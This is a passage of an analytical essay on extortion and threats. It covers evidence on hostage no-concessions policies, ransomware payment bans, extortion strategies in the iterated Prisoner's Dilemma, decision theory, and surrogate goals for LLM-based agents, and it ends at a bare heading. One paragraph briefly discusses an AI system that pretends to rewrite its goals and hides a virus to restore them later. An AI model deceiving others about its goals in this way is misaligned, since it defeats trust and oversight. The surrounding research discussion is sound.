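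The harm from refusing is hard to know in advance because it depends on who the hostages are. Suppose a government rates the harm from conceding at 10, including the damage to its reputation, and the harm from refusing at 4 if the hostage is a soldier and 30 if the hostages are a class of schoolchildren. It will keep its pledge not to concede for the soldier and break it for the children, so terrorists who understand this will look for schoolchildren. Despite its policy of not negotiating, Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the children whom terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974.

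A CDT agent that hasn't committed itself in advance has the same problem when the blackmail letter arrives. Sandler and Arce think a government would need an outside restraint to keep its word, such as a constitutional amendment or severe punishment for officials who negotiate.

The condition about the terrorists' aims may be the hardest to satisfy. *Calculating Terror* (Laster 2013) models two types of hostage-taker. A "kidnapper" acts only if he expects the government to bargain, whereas a "killer" takes hostages whatever he expects and kills them even if the government meets his demands. Refusal can deter a kidnapper but not a killer, who is an unresponsive threatener, and conceding to a killer gains the government nothing. A government that doesn't know which type it faces may therefore refuse someone who would have released the hostages.

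The American policy began without any such analysis. Brian Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking at the RAND Corporation since 1972, tells its history in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018). When guerrillas seized the US ambassador to Brazil in 1969, Washington held that the host government should do whatever was necessary to free him, and Brazil released 15 prisoners. A year later, Uruguay refused to release prisoners in exchange for an American police adviser. US officials considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information, but his captors killed him before any ransom was paid.

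In 1973 the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked President Nixon about the demands, he said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard the news and murdered both diplomats within hours. Nixon's answer about this one case became the general policy.

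The government later broke the policy in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, expecting Iran to get American hostages in Lebanon released. Jenkins notes that some hostages went free while the groups holding them seized others, which gave the groups a supply of hostages to trade.

The policy also has many exceptions. It doesn't stop American families or companies from paying. Washington exchanges prisoners with insurgents in wartime and has often let other governments make concessions on its behalf. American officials see good reasons for these distinctions, but a kidnapper in Lebanon or Colombia may conclude that someone will probably pay for an American. The policy is therefore a considerably weaker commitment than "never pay".

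### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The best-known statistical evidence that no-ransom policies reduce kidnapping comes from Brandt, George and Sandler's *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016). They studied kidnappings by terrorists from 1978 to 2013 and compared three groups of countries by the victims' nationality: the United States and Britain; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries known for making concessions, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The last two groups overlap. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which the kidnappers won some concession.

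| Victims' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Countries known for concessions | 20.2% | 23.8% |

These figures include concessions by third parties, which may help explain the high American figure in the earlier period. After 2001, the countries with a reputation for paying conceded only about twice as often as the others. To a kidnapper who cares only about concessions, this difference matters only if the minimum chance of a concession he would accept is between about 10% and 24%. If his minimum were lower, he would find any of these victims worth taking, and if it were higher, he would take none of them.

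Brandt and colleagues treated the number of kidnappings in each period as a random count whose average could depend on earlier events, including the terrorists' past successes in negotiation. Because kidnapping can also increase for many other reasons, such as a new war, their model allowed the average to shift at dates called changepoints, which they estimated from the data.

For 2001–2013, Brandt and colleagues found that negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For the whole period from 1978, the range was 26% to 57%. The 87% figure is for the United States and Britain, which they think avoided that increase by mostly refusing. The corresponding estimates for the other two groups were increases of 80% after 2006 and 72% after 2008.

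A university press release about the research, Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, reports the result differently. According to the release, countries that negotiated faced up to 87% more kidnappings than countries that did not, yet the United States had the most victims of any country, 84 since 2001. The estimate compares the kidnappings that occurred with those expected if the kidnappers had been either more or less successful. Sandler said that Americans will be the main target "no matter what we do", and that concessions would only make this worse. He also said that a country that gets one hostage back by giving in can expect to lose roughly one more.

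The American and British estimate rests on few events, since kidnappers won concessions in only about a tenth of those cases. It shows what happened after occasional concessions by two countries otherwise known for refusing. Regular payment might have had a larger effect, by making success more likely, or a smaller one, if kidnappers had already learned all they could from the first few payments. In the chain-store models, for example, a chain loses its whole reputation the first time it gives in.

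In *Negotiating with terrorists*, Arin, Feess and Reich (2011) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They examined 1,448 incidents in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005, of which 1,052 were kidnappings and the rest included hijackings and sieges. Someone negotiated in about a third of all the incidents, and the terrorists got at least part of what they wanted in about a sixth. For each country and year, the researchers built an index of terror from the number of incidents, deaths and hostages, and tested whether it was higher when negotiation was more common. They allowed for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. Because a wave of kidnappings might lead governments to negotiate, they also used earlier values of the data to try to isolate the effect of negotiation.

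A 1% rise in the negotiation rate was associated with a rise of about 0.72% in the index. The index is a logarithm, so this rise is smaller than it sounds. By the paper's estimates, if the average country stopped negotiating, the combined count of incidents, deaths and hostages would fall by a little over a quarter.

Arin and colleagues also concluded that failed negotiations are worse than successful ones, because the index rose by only 0.37% with a 1% rise in the rate of success. But success was half as common as negotiation, so a 1% rise in its rate is half as many percentage points. A ten-percentage-point increase in either rate had almost the same estimated effect. Better evidence for their view is that success no longer had a statistically significant effect when they included both rates in the same calculation. Terrorists may take a government's willingness to talk as a sign that it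 will eventually pay.

They found no sign that terrorists who were refused turned to bombings instead, or that negotiating in one country affected terror in others. Results for single countries were less consistent, with more negotiation followed by more terror in Iraq and Lebanon but less in Colombia.

### What the raw counts show

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The Washington think tank compiled a list of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. The two countries that refuse to pay, the United States and Britain, ranked first and fourth, with 225 and 137 hostages. Italy ranked second with 148, and France third with 143.

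These totals don't measure how likely an individual traveller was to become a hostage, because they don't account for how many people from each country were in dangerous places. Unusually many Americans might have been there, or kidnappers might have preferred them for political reasons, so Americans could top the list even if refusing to pay had prevented many kidnappings. The totals are evidence against the claim that refusal makes a country's citizens safe, but they can't show that refusal has no effect.

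The two sides also rely on different data. The database Jenkins uses records 94 kidnappings of Americans from 2000 to 2016, less than half the number of American hostages in the New America list, which includes captives of pirates. From 1970 to 2016 the database records 356, about eight a year, with annual totals ranging from one to 19. With numbers this small, a policy could have a substantial effect without producing a visible trend. Secret payments make the comparison harder still, because a government that seems to have refused may have paid through somebody else.

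Jenkins thinks many kidnappers don't know about the American policy, don't believe it or don't care. Unknown perpetrators, probably mostly criminal gangs after cash, carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings. Such gangs would take a family's money as gladly as a government's. Individuals or remote tribal groups, who are unlikely to have understood the policy, carried out another 18. Terrorists also take hostages for publicity or as protection against bombing, and sometimes make impossible demands so that they can blame a government for the deaths. If these benefits outweigh the drawbacks of holding and killing a hostage, a kidnapper will take one even if he is certain that nobody will pay.

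Many kidnappers also seize whoever is available. A 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which Jenkins reviews, found little evidence that jihadist groups chose victims by nationality. If they don't, an American's chance of capture depends on how often foreigners in general bring in a ransom, and a US refusal to pay protects Americans very little. Similarly, one shopkeeper gains little by resolving not to pay when extortionists can't tell her from her neighbours.

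But this explanation doesn't show that ransoms have no effect on kidnapping. If kidnappers seize any foreigner they can find, a French ransom makes kidnapping more profitable and so puts Americans and Britons at greater risk too. Comparisons between nationalities would miss this effect because it raises the numbers for all of them. The New America finding is therefore compatible with the view that paying attracts more kidnappings, but it is harder to reconcile with Brandt and colleagues' finding that concessions to a group of countries raised kidnappings of that group's own citizens. Jenkins suggests one partial explanation, which is that many kidnappings after 2001 took place in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find.

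### What refusal costs the hostages

No-ransom policies seem to affect what happens to hostages more clearly than who is taken. New America found that jihadist groups had freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Among the hostages ISIS held in Syria, 14 of 16 continental Europeans went free, but none of the four Americans did.

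France allows a rough before-and-after comparison because in 2010 it decided to pay less often and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in the database came after a failed rescue that year. But some of those people died in rescue attempts or were killed in reprisals, so refusing to pay was only part of the cause. France also kept paying in some cases.

Paying ransoms could save hostages' lives even if it led to more kidnappings. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadists murdered 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western ones. At that rate, if jihadists took 100 Americans under a policy of refusal, they would kill 47. If paying raised the number taken by 87%, Brandt and colleagues' highest estimate, and reduced the death rate to 12%, jihadists would take 187 and kill about 22.

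That assumes refusal explains the whole difference in death rates. Jihadists' hostility to the United States, which Jenkins regards as a major cause, probably explains part of it. If paying reduced the American death rate only to 30%, about 56 of the 187 would die, nine more than under refusal. If paying reduced it to about 25%, the same number of hostages would die under either policy.

The estimate also leaves out the 87 additional people who would go through captivity, and anyone the kidnappers killed with the help of the ransom money. Some groups depend on ransoms more than others. New America found that ransoms for Westerners were only a minor part of ISIS's income, while Jenkins describes kidnapping as a principal source of funds for al-Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen. A government could therefore have good reason to refuse to pay even if refusing deterred nobody.

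### Arrests, diversion and bans on paying

In Brazil, kidnappers who had won the release of 15 prisoners for the American ambassador later obtained 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. This suggests that concessions attracted more threats, but kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused to make them. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in both countries, and Jenkins thinks this was mainly because the authorities had crushed the groups responsible, often brutally.

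He also points out that American families routinely pay ransoms in ordinary criminal kidnappings inside the United States. Such kidnappings are still uncommon because kidnappers are likely to end up in prison. In the example based on Selten's model, when the chance of capture rose from 5% to 20%, more than twice as many families could pay before kidnapping became worthwhile. Punishment is less of a deterrent to people willing to die. Brandt and colleagues found that killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalists among the kidnappers.

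In Argentina, the government refused to give in to kidnappers but companies were willing to pay, so guerrillas turned from officials to company executives. They first demanded that companies distribute food to the poor, and later demanded cash. Ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions, and the kidnappings continued until the military destroyed the guerrilla groups along with much of the peaceful opposition. The government's refusal had probably made officials less attractive victims, but it put people whose employers would pay at greater risk.

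A law against all ransom payments might prevent this. Italy and Colombia both tried one for a time, but Jenkins reports little apparent effect and suspects that such laws mainly lead people to negotiate in secret. Enforcing them also means prosecuting families for trying to save their relatives, which is difficult and would seem repugnant to many people. A ban gives kidnappers little reason to stop if they expect families to pay secretly and prosecutors to ignore it.

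### Ransomware

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money for the key. Many attackers also copy the files and threaten to publish them. The attacker resembles Selten's kidnapper in most respects, but he has less to lose if the victim refuses to pay. He has nobody to guard or feed, he can leave the files encrypted without further effort or expense, and he may be in a country where the police won't arrest him.

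The threshold is therefore likely to be very low. Suppose an attack costs $5,000 to carry out and the attacker demands $200,000. If a refusal costs him nothing further, the attack is worthwhile as long as more than 2.5% of victims pay. If he could sell a refuser's data for $3,000, the threshold would fall to about 1%. If the data sold for $5,000 or more, a policy of refusal could not deter him, because he would attack even if nobody paid.

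Governments can more easily forbid ransomware payments than kidnapping ransoms, because refusing to pay usually puts data and services at risk rather than a hostage's life. Refusal can still endanger patients when the victim is a hospital. In 2021 North Carolina prohibited its state agencies and local governments from paying, and Florida did the same in 2022. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure.

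Such a law provides the outside restraint that Sandler and Arce thought a no-negotiation pledge would need. An official who has lost access to a city's records can't easily make an exception. The ban is also public, so an attacker who selects his victims can learn that a town council is not allowed to pay. In this respect, the conditions for deterrence are better than they were for American hostages, whose families and allies could always pay instead.

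Banning public bodies from paying does little to deter attackers who don't select their victims. Suppose public bodies make up a tenth of an attacker's targets and 30% of all his victims pay. If a ban stops every public body from paying, the overall rate falls to 27%, which is still more than ten times the threshold in the first example. An attacker who sends the same software to everyone will go on hitting public bodies, which will no longer be able to pay to recover their files. An attacker who can tell his targets apart may leave public bodies alone and concentrate on private companies, as the guerrillas did in Argentina.

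A government would have to stop nearly all private payments as well to bring the rate below 2.5% for everyone. It may be more practical to make attacks cost more or yield less. If better security raised the cost of an attack to $50,000, the threshold would rise to 25%. Backups give victims less reason to pay to recover their files, but they don't stop attackers from publishing those files.

A fall in ransom payments by public bodies would show only that they were obeying the ban. To find out whether the ban deters attackers, researchers would have to compare attempted attacks on those bodies with attempts on similar bodies elsewhere that can still pay. They would also need to count attacks on nearby private companies, in case the attackers had switched to targeting them.

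## Do repeated games and evolution favour agents that resist extortion?

Field data can only suggest the effects of refusing to pay ransoms, because nobody can rerun the same kidnappings under a different policy. In a laboratory or a computer model, researchers can match the same extortioner against many victims and compare how well the victims do. Most of this work uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated many times with the same payoffs as before: each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

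### Extortion by formula

Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can fix the ratio between the two players' gains, whatever the opponent does. The player fixing the ratio needs to remember only the previous round, and a longer memory doesn't help the opponent.

Suppose an extortioner wants to gain three times as much as his victim, where each player's gain is their payoff minus the 1 they would get from mutual defection. After each round, he subtracts three times her gain from his own. To get his probability of cooperating in the next round, he divides the result by 26, then adds 1 if he cooperated in the round just played.

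| Last round | His gain minus three times hers | Chance that he cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
| Only he cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| Only she cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 27% |
| Both defected | 0 | 0% |

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a simple proof that this works. The extortioner's chance of cooperating rises when his gain is more than three times hers and falls when it is less. A probability can't rise or fall forever, so the changes must average out to zero over a long game, which requires his average gain to be three times hers.

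The victim can't change the ratio, but she can change how much there is to share.

| How often she cooperates | His average | Her average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Her best reply is to cooperate every time, although he will then defect in about 36% of rounds. He could demand a higher ratio, but his average payoff would never exceed 4.33, and the higher the ratio, the less reason she would have to cooperate.

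The extortioner's defections punish refusal just as a threat would, though nobody announces a threat in this game. Press and Dyson say that if the victim adjusts her play only to raise her own score, he can leave his strategy unchanged. If she realises that he might change it, they are playing an ultimatum game, and she can hold out for better terms. Defecting every time lowers her score by 0.91 a round and his by 2.73. The shopkeeper was in a weaker bargaining position, since refusing cost her 40 more than paying and left the extortionist only 12 worse off. But if the extortioner won't change his strategy, holding out gains the victim nothing, as with any unresponsive threatener.

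The victim can also commit to her own strategy first. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, describe "unbending" strategies. An extortioner who faces one of these earns less the more unequal his demand is. Some unbending strategies are generous, including one which ensures that whenever the average payoffs fall below the 3 that each player would get from full cooperation, the victim falls short of 3 by three times as much as the extortioner does.

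| Ratio he demands | His average | Her average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal gains) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.71 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 1.14 |

An extortioner who wants the highest score will therefore ask for equal gains. Yudkowsky's policy of sometimes accepting unfair offers has the same effect. But if the extortioner demands a ratio of 3 and never reconsiders, the unbending victim averages 1.50, when she would average 1.91 by cooperating fully. Each player does best by refusing to adapt while the other gives way, so they are in a commitment race.

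### What people do when a program extorts them

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, at 10 cents a point. The researchers didn't tell them how long the game would last or that they were playing a program. Two programs were extortionate, with ratios of 3 and 1.5, and two were generous, designed never to outscore the student in the long run. A student could expect to earn the most against any of the four by cooperating in every round.

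Students facing an extortionate program cooperated in 34.2% of rounds, compared with 67.7% for those facing a generous one. In the last ten rounds, the rates were 39.7% and 76.0%. A third of the students facing extortion never cooperated in those ten rounds, compared with only one of the 30 facing a generous program.

The extortionate programs outscored their human partners, but the generous programs, taken together, earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. The harsher extortionate program earned 19.2 cents a round, about half of the 37.3 cents it would have earned with full cooperation. The more generous of the two generous programs earned 23.7 cents.

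The students earned less because they resisted. Against the harsher program, a student who cooperated 10% less often lost 1.1 cents a round, while the program lost 2.9 cents. Students facing that program took home €17.65 on average, including €10 for turning up. They could have expected about €21.45 if they had cooperated throughout.

The students may have been resisting unfairness, or they may not have realised that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues favour the first explanation, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives, yet students learned to cooperate with them. More than half the students also said that a concern for equality had influenced them. However, an extortionate program often defects against someone who has just cooperated, which makes it harder for students to discover that cooperating earns more in the long run.

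Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, separated some of these influences with 256 students. They used the harsher extortionate program and the most generous program, for either 60 or 500 rounds, and told only half the students that they were playing a computer. When students didn't know this, the generous program again earned more, and its lead was larger over 500 rounds than over 60. When they did know, the two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds, but over 500 the extortionate program averaged 2.94 and the generous one 2.26. These students cooperated with the extortionate program 76% of the time in the last hundred rounds, and in the last 60 it averaged 3.13, more than constant mutual cooperation would have earned it.

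Given enough time, then, most of these students treated an extortionate machine as a fixed obstacle. They may have felt that a machine can't be unfair, or they may have seen no hope of changing its behaviour. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't include a human opponent with a visibly fixed strategy, a comparison that Wang and colleagues suggest for future work. If the second explanation is right, an extortioner can gain by having a program that he can't overrule make his demands.

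People also try to extort one another. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that the attempts succeeded only in games where extortion is part of an equilibrium. In other games, they just destroyed cooperation.

Resistance is also less effective when the extortioner has more power or cares about winning. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace a partner. Of the 29 players who could, 13 became extortioners. They made 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 for the rest, while their partners made 16.1. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortioners who earn a bonus for outscoring their partners don't back down when the partners resist.

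### What spreads and what dies out

In evolutionary models, strategies with high scores become more common, so an extortioner who does well soon meets other extortioners. If two players each insist on gaining three times as much as the other, neither can gain anything beyond the payoff of 1 from mutual defection. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak made this point in an online discussion of Press and Dyson's result, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012).

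With Hilbe, they then simulated populations in which players copy successful strategies and occasionally try new ones. In populations of more than about ten, extortion was no more common than chance would predict, but it helped cooperation get started. Among players who always defect, an extortioner does no worse than the rest, so extortion can spread by luck. Once constant defectors are rare, they can be replaced by players using win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. Against an extortioner with a ratio of 3, this strategy has the advantage in any population of more than four. Extortion can last in very small populations, because a player there benefits from lowering the payoffs of its few rivals. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) likewise describes extortion as a Trojan horse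 for cooperation in games between neighbours.

In Stewart and Plotkin's (2013) *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a thousand simulated populations of 100 players started with extortionate strategies and on average evolved towards generous ones. A generous player scores less than a defector it meets, but two generous players get the full benefit of cooperation. A generous strategy must still penalise defection enough to prevent another strategy from displacing it. In a population of 100, this means that for every point a generous player falls short of the payoff from full cooperation, the other player must fall short by at least about 0.51 points.

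These results apply to a single population in which anyone may meet anyone else. Extortionists and shopkeepers are more like two populations, since extortionists mostly meet shopkeepers. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund modelled this case with host animals and the microbes living inside them. When the microbes evolved faster, they adapted to their hosts by cooperating, and the hosts came to extort them, taking more than 90% of the gains in one simulation. The hosts benefited from evolving slowly because, if they had adapted as fast as the microbes, they would have gained by always defecting against their cooperative partners, and the arrangement would have collapsed. So evolution favours resistance most clearly when extortionists often meet each other, which is seldom true of kidnappers or blackmailers.

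### Vengeful preferences

Evolution can also shape what people want. The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari developed this idea in the early 1990s as the "indirect evolutionary approach". People in their models choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, but material success determines which preferences spread. A taste for revenge can therefore spread even if every act of revenge leaves the avenger materially worse off.

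Suppose some shopkeepers hate giving in so much that they would rather lose 50 than pay 10. If extortionists can recognise these vengeful shopkeepers, they threaten only the others, and the vengeful ones do better. If extortionists can't recognise them, they threaten everyone as long as more than one shopkeeper in six would pay. The vengeful shopkeepers then lose 50 each time while the others lose 10, so the trait dies out. If extortionists recognise a vengeful shopkeeper with probability *z*, and leave her alone when they do, her expected loss is 50(1 − *z*), which is below 10 only when *z* is above 80%.

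The economist Robert Frank gave a similar account of anger in *Passions within Reason* (1988). A person known to lose her temper will retaliate even when doing so leaves her worse off, so others are less likely to cheat her. This works only if anger is hard to fake, because extortionists would soon ignore a signal that anyone could produce. Frank pointed to facial expressions that few people can make at will.

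Schwarz uses this kind of explanation in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He accepts that situations like blackmail were probably common in human evolution, but argues that evolution could have favoured supposedly irrational choices, such as refusing to pay, by changing people's preferences and leaving their reasoning alone. In his example, Donald is too proud to submit to a blackmailer called Stormy and would rather they were both ruined, so CDT tells him to refuse. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about what happens to others, although he concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT.

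Donald and Fiona would both deter a blackmailer who can predict them, but they differ when a threat arrives anyway. Fiona refuses only if her policy prevents enough threats, so she would pay a blackmailer who sends the same letter to everybody. Donald would refuse him too, but refusing gets Donald what he most wants, so Schwarz can't object that Donald is sacrificing himself for the sake of threats he never received. Evolution can produce vengeful extortionists in the same way, and when one of them threatens someone like Donald, both will be ruined.

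In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider an AI system that can rewrite its own goals. It might give itself a strong aversion to paying blackmailers in order to discourage them. This helps only if others can see the change, and they have reason to doubt it, because the system would do even better by only pretending to change. They may suspect, for example, that it has hidden a virus that will later restore its old goals. The system also has to define blackmail narrowly enough that it will still pay for ordinary purchases, such as a coffee.

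### Does selection favour a decision theory?

Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, applied the indirect approach to ways of reasoning. In their model, one type of player takes its own predictability into account and takes only the closed box, while the other ignores it and takes both boxes. Evolution favours the players who take only the closed box. Albert and Heiner show that this requires no unusual assumptions about causation, since the predictors can see a player's type before they act.

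DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that selection doesn't clearly favour theories like FDT. He thinks it rewards agents whose visible traits lead others to treat them well, and that a CDT agent can acquire such traits by making commitments others can see. He doesn't think it rewards an agent for acting as though others had seen a commitment when they hadn't. If an agent expects to gain from an aggressive demand, and its opponent will commit before learning anything about the agent's policy, he sees no strong reason for selection to favour asking for a fair share.

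One reader objected that a CDT agent would commit itself to act like an LDT agent in all such situations, or else end up poorer than one. Another thought that if CDT agents often turn themselves into LDT agents, LDT can fairly be said to be winning. DiGiovanni replied that CDT and LDT still differ wherever a commitment influences nobody. He compared the CDT agent to a consequentialist who follows strict rules because they have good consequences, but is still a consequentialist.

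Some of this is a dispute about labels, but one of their examples, counterfactual mugging, raises a substantive question. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, provided he predicts that you would have paid on tails. DiGiovanni thinks selection would work against paying if the agent had no chance to commit beforehand, because paying then only loses the agent $100. But selection also depends on what agents receive when the coin lands heads. If a thousand people disposed to pay each face a separate toss and the predictor judges them correctly, together they lose about $50,000 and gain about $5 million, while people who would refuse get nothing. The result is the same whether or not they had a chance to commit beforehand.

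The same is true of retro blackmail, in which a researcher predicts an AI system's response from its original code. A system whose original code would have led it to refuse never faces the virus, so it ends up richer. This fits DiGiovanni's view that selection rewards what others can observe. But it also means selection can favour refusing where a CDT agent would see no point in committing to refuse. How much this matters depends on how often anyone can make such predictions, and DiGiovanni thinks such situations are much rarer in everyday life than supporters of FDT suppose.

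Training can favour the opposite behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) is about programs that learn from experience. These programs estimate the value of each action in each situation and increasingly choose the one that looks best. Their rewards depend on their policy as well as their action, because others may know that policy. The paper proves that such a program can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, under which each action it takes is the best one available to an agent with that policy. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes always adds 5 to the reward, so a program that keeps trying both options can settle only on taking both. It then earns 5 a round, although it would earn 10 if it always took one box.

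Bell and colleagues illustrate the problem with self-driving cars. Suppose a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and it learns that careful driving is better. Once many such cars are on the road and drivers know how they behave, people start cutting in front of them. The car has in effect learned to swerve in Chicken, because other drivers couldn't exploit a reputation for swerving during its trials. Bell and colleagues cite reports that human drivers already bully timid automated cars.

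A program that learned to deal with extortion in this way would have the same difficulty. Each time it was threatened, it would lose 10 by paying and 50 by refusing. If it happened to learn refusal first and the threats stopped completely, it might go on refusing, because the proof covers only situations that keep recurring. But if occasional threats still came by mistake and it kept trying both responses, it could settle only on paying, and extortionists who knew this would threaten it more often.

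This kind of training compares responses to a threat that has already arrived, as Schwarz does when he compares decision theories, whereas evolution selects agents on everything that happens to them, including how often they are threatened. Bell and colleagues note that other researchers have studied learners that assign values to whole policies, and that these usually converge on the policy with the best average result. Such a learner could discover that refusing gives better results, provided that the extortionists it met in training could tell which policy it was trying.

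## Can the damage from threats be reduced without settling who gives in?

Even agents that have learned to resist extortion will sometimes meet a threatener who carries out the threat anyway. If a shopkeeper refuses to pay and the extortionist burns down her shop, she loses 50, he loses 2, and nobody gains. They may never agree about which of them should have given in. But if he had threatened to do something that made him lose the same 2 and did her no real harm, she could still have refused and he could still have carried out the threat, without destroying her shop.

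A surrogate goal is meant to arrange this in advance. It is an extra goal that a target adopts, or gives to an agent acting for her, so that threateners will aim at it instead of at what she values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The first published account was Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). In its example, a woman who fears death threats makes herself care even more about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere, and if she refuses and he carries out his threat, the result is a sphere rather than a death.

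### Threatening to burn money

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example. Bob has left some of his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice wants him out of the local market, and threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves. Bob therefore tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the adverts. She can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she burns it, she loses the same $100 she would have spent on the adverts, but Bob loses nothing.

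Suppose that Bob would lose $500 and Alice would gain $300 if he left the market. Suppose also that the adverts would cost him $2,000 and her $100, and that his agent gives in to the threat of adverts 40% of the time. Alice then expects to gain 0.4 × $300 − 0.6 × $100 = $60 from threatening adverts. Her next move depends on how the agent responds to the threat of burning money.

| Agent gives in to burning | Alice's average from threatening to burn | What she threatens | Bob's average loss |
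|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −$100 | Adverts | $1,400 |
| 30% of the time | $20 | Adverts | $1,400 |
| 40% | $60 | Either | $1,400 or $200 |
| 60% | $140 | Burning | $300 |

If the agent gives in less often to burning than to adverts, Alice keeps threatening adverts and the surrogate goal achieves nothing. If it gives in more often to burning, she switches to that threat, but Bob loses the market more often and Alice gains more from threatening him than she used to. So the agent should give in equally often to both threats.

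At that point Alice has no reason to prefer either threat, and she may still choose the adverts. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful threat, which here is the adverts. If it gives in to that threat only 39% of the time, Alice expects $56 from it and $60 from threatening to burn, so she threatens to burn. But Alice may ignore the surrogate goal, perhaps because she has not understood it. Bob's agent then refuses the real threat more often than Bob would have chosen, which costs him another $15 on average in this example.

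### Does a surrogate goal attract threats?

Threatening Bob is worthwhile for Alice if his agent gives in more than 25% of the time. It gives in more often than that, so Alice would have threatened him with or without the surrogate goal. The surrogate goal doesn't change the threshold as long as both threats cost her the same. Baumann calls such a goal "threatener-neutral".

The costs may well differ. Suppose the adverts would also expose Alice to the risk of a libel suit, which she counts as another $50. Threatening to run them is then worthwhile only if the agent gives in more than a third of the time, while the threshold for burning $100 is still 25%. The surrogate goal would therefore turn an agent that gives in 30% of the time into a target. To avoid this, the agent should treat the adverts as equivalent to burning $150. The right figure will change with the law and the price of advertising,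 so Baumann suggests tying the surrogate goal to the original one by a rule that adjusts to circumstances.

A surrogate goal could also be chosen to make threats less profitable, but Baumann thinks this is risky. Threateners would have a reason to punish anyone who adopted such a goal, which they wouldn't have if the goal left threats as profitable as before. They would aim the punishment at what the target originally cared about.

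Bob often won't know what the adverts would cost Alice. If she owns the local paper and can run them for $80, she expects $72 from threatening adverts and only $60 from threatening to burn $100, so she threatens adverts. The agent could respond by taking a threat to burn $80 just as seriously, but then the threshold falls from 25% to 21% for everyone, including people whose adverts would cost the full $100. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, describes this as a trade-off between deflecting more threats and keeping a stronger bargaining position. Baumann's later model, in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), concerns threateners who alone know how much carrying out each threat would hurt their reputation.

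A threatener might also threaten both things at once to raise the stakes. Burning money has an advantage over the platinum sphere here, because Alice can raise the stakes by offering to burn more. An extortionist who wants a woman's whole family to pay may also go back to threatening her life, because her relatives care about her life but not about the sphere.

The new goal might not last. A woman who has truly come to dread the sphere has the same reason to protect that goal as she once had to protect her life, and might deflect threats from it with yet another surrogate. Yudkowsky, who came up with surrogate goals independently, thought this problem defeated the idea. Baumann thinks she could commit to making no further changes. He also thinks an updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals at all, because it could follow a policy of taking threats involving the sphere seriously.

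### Safe Pareto improvements

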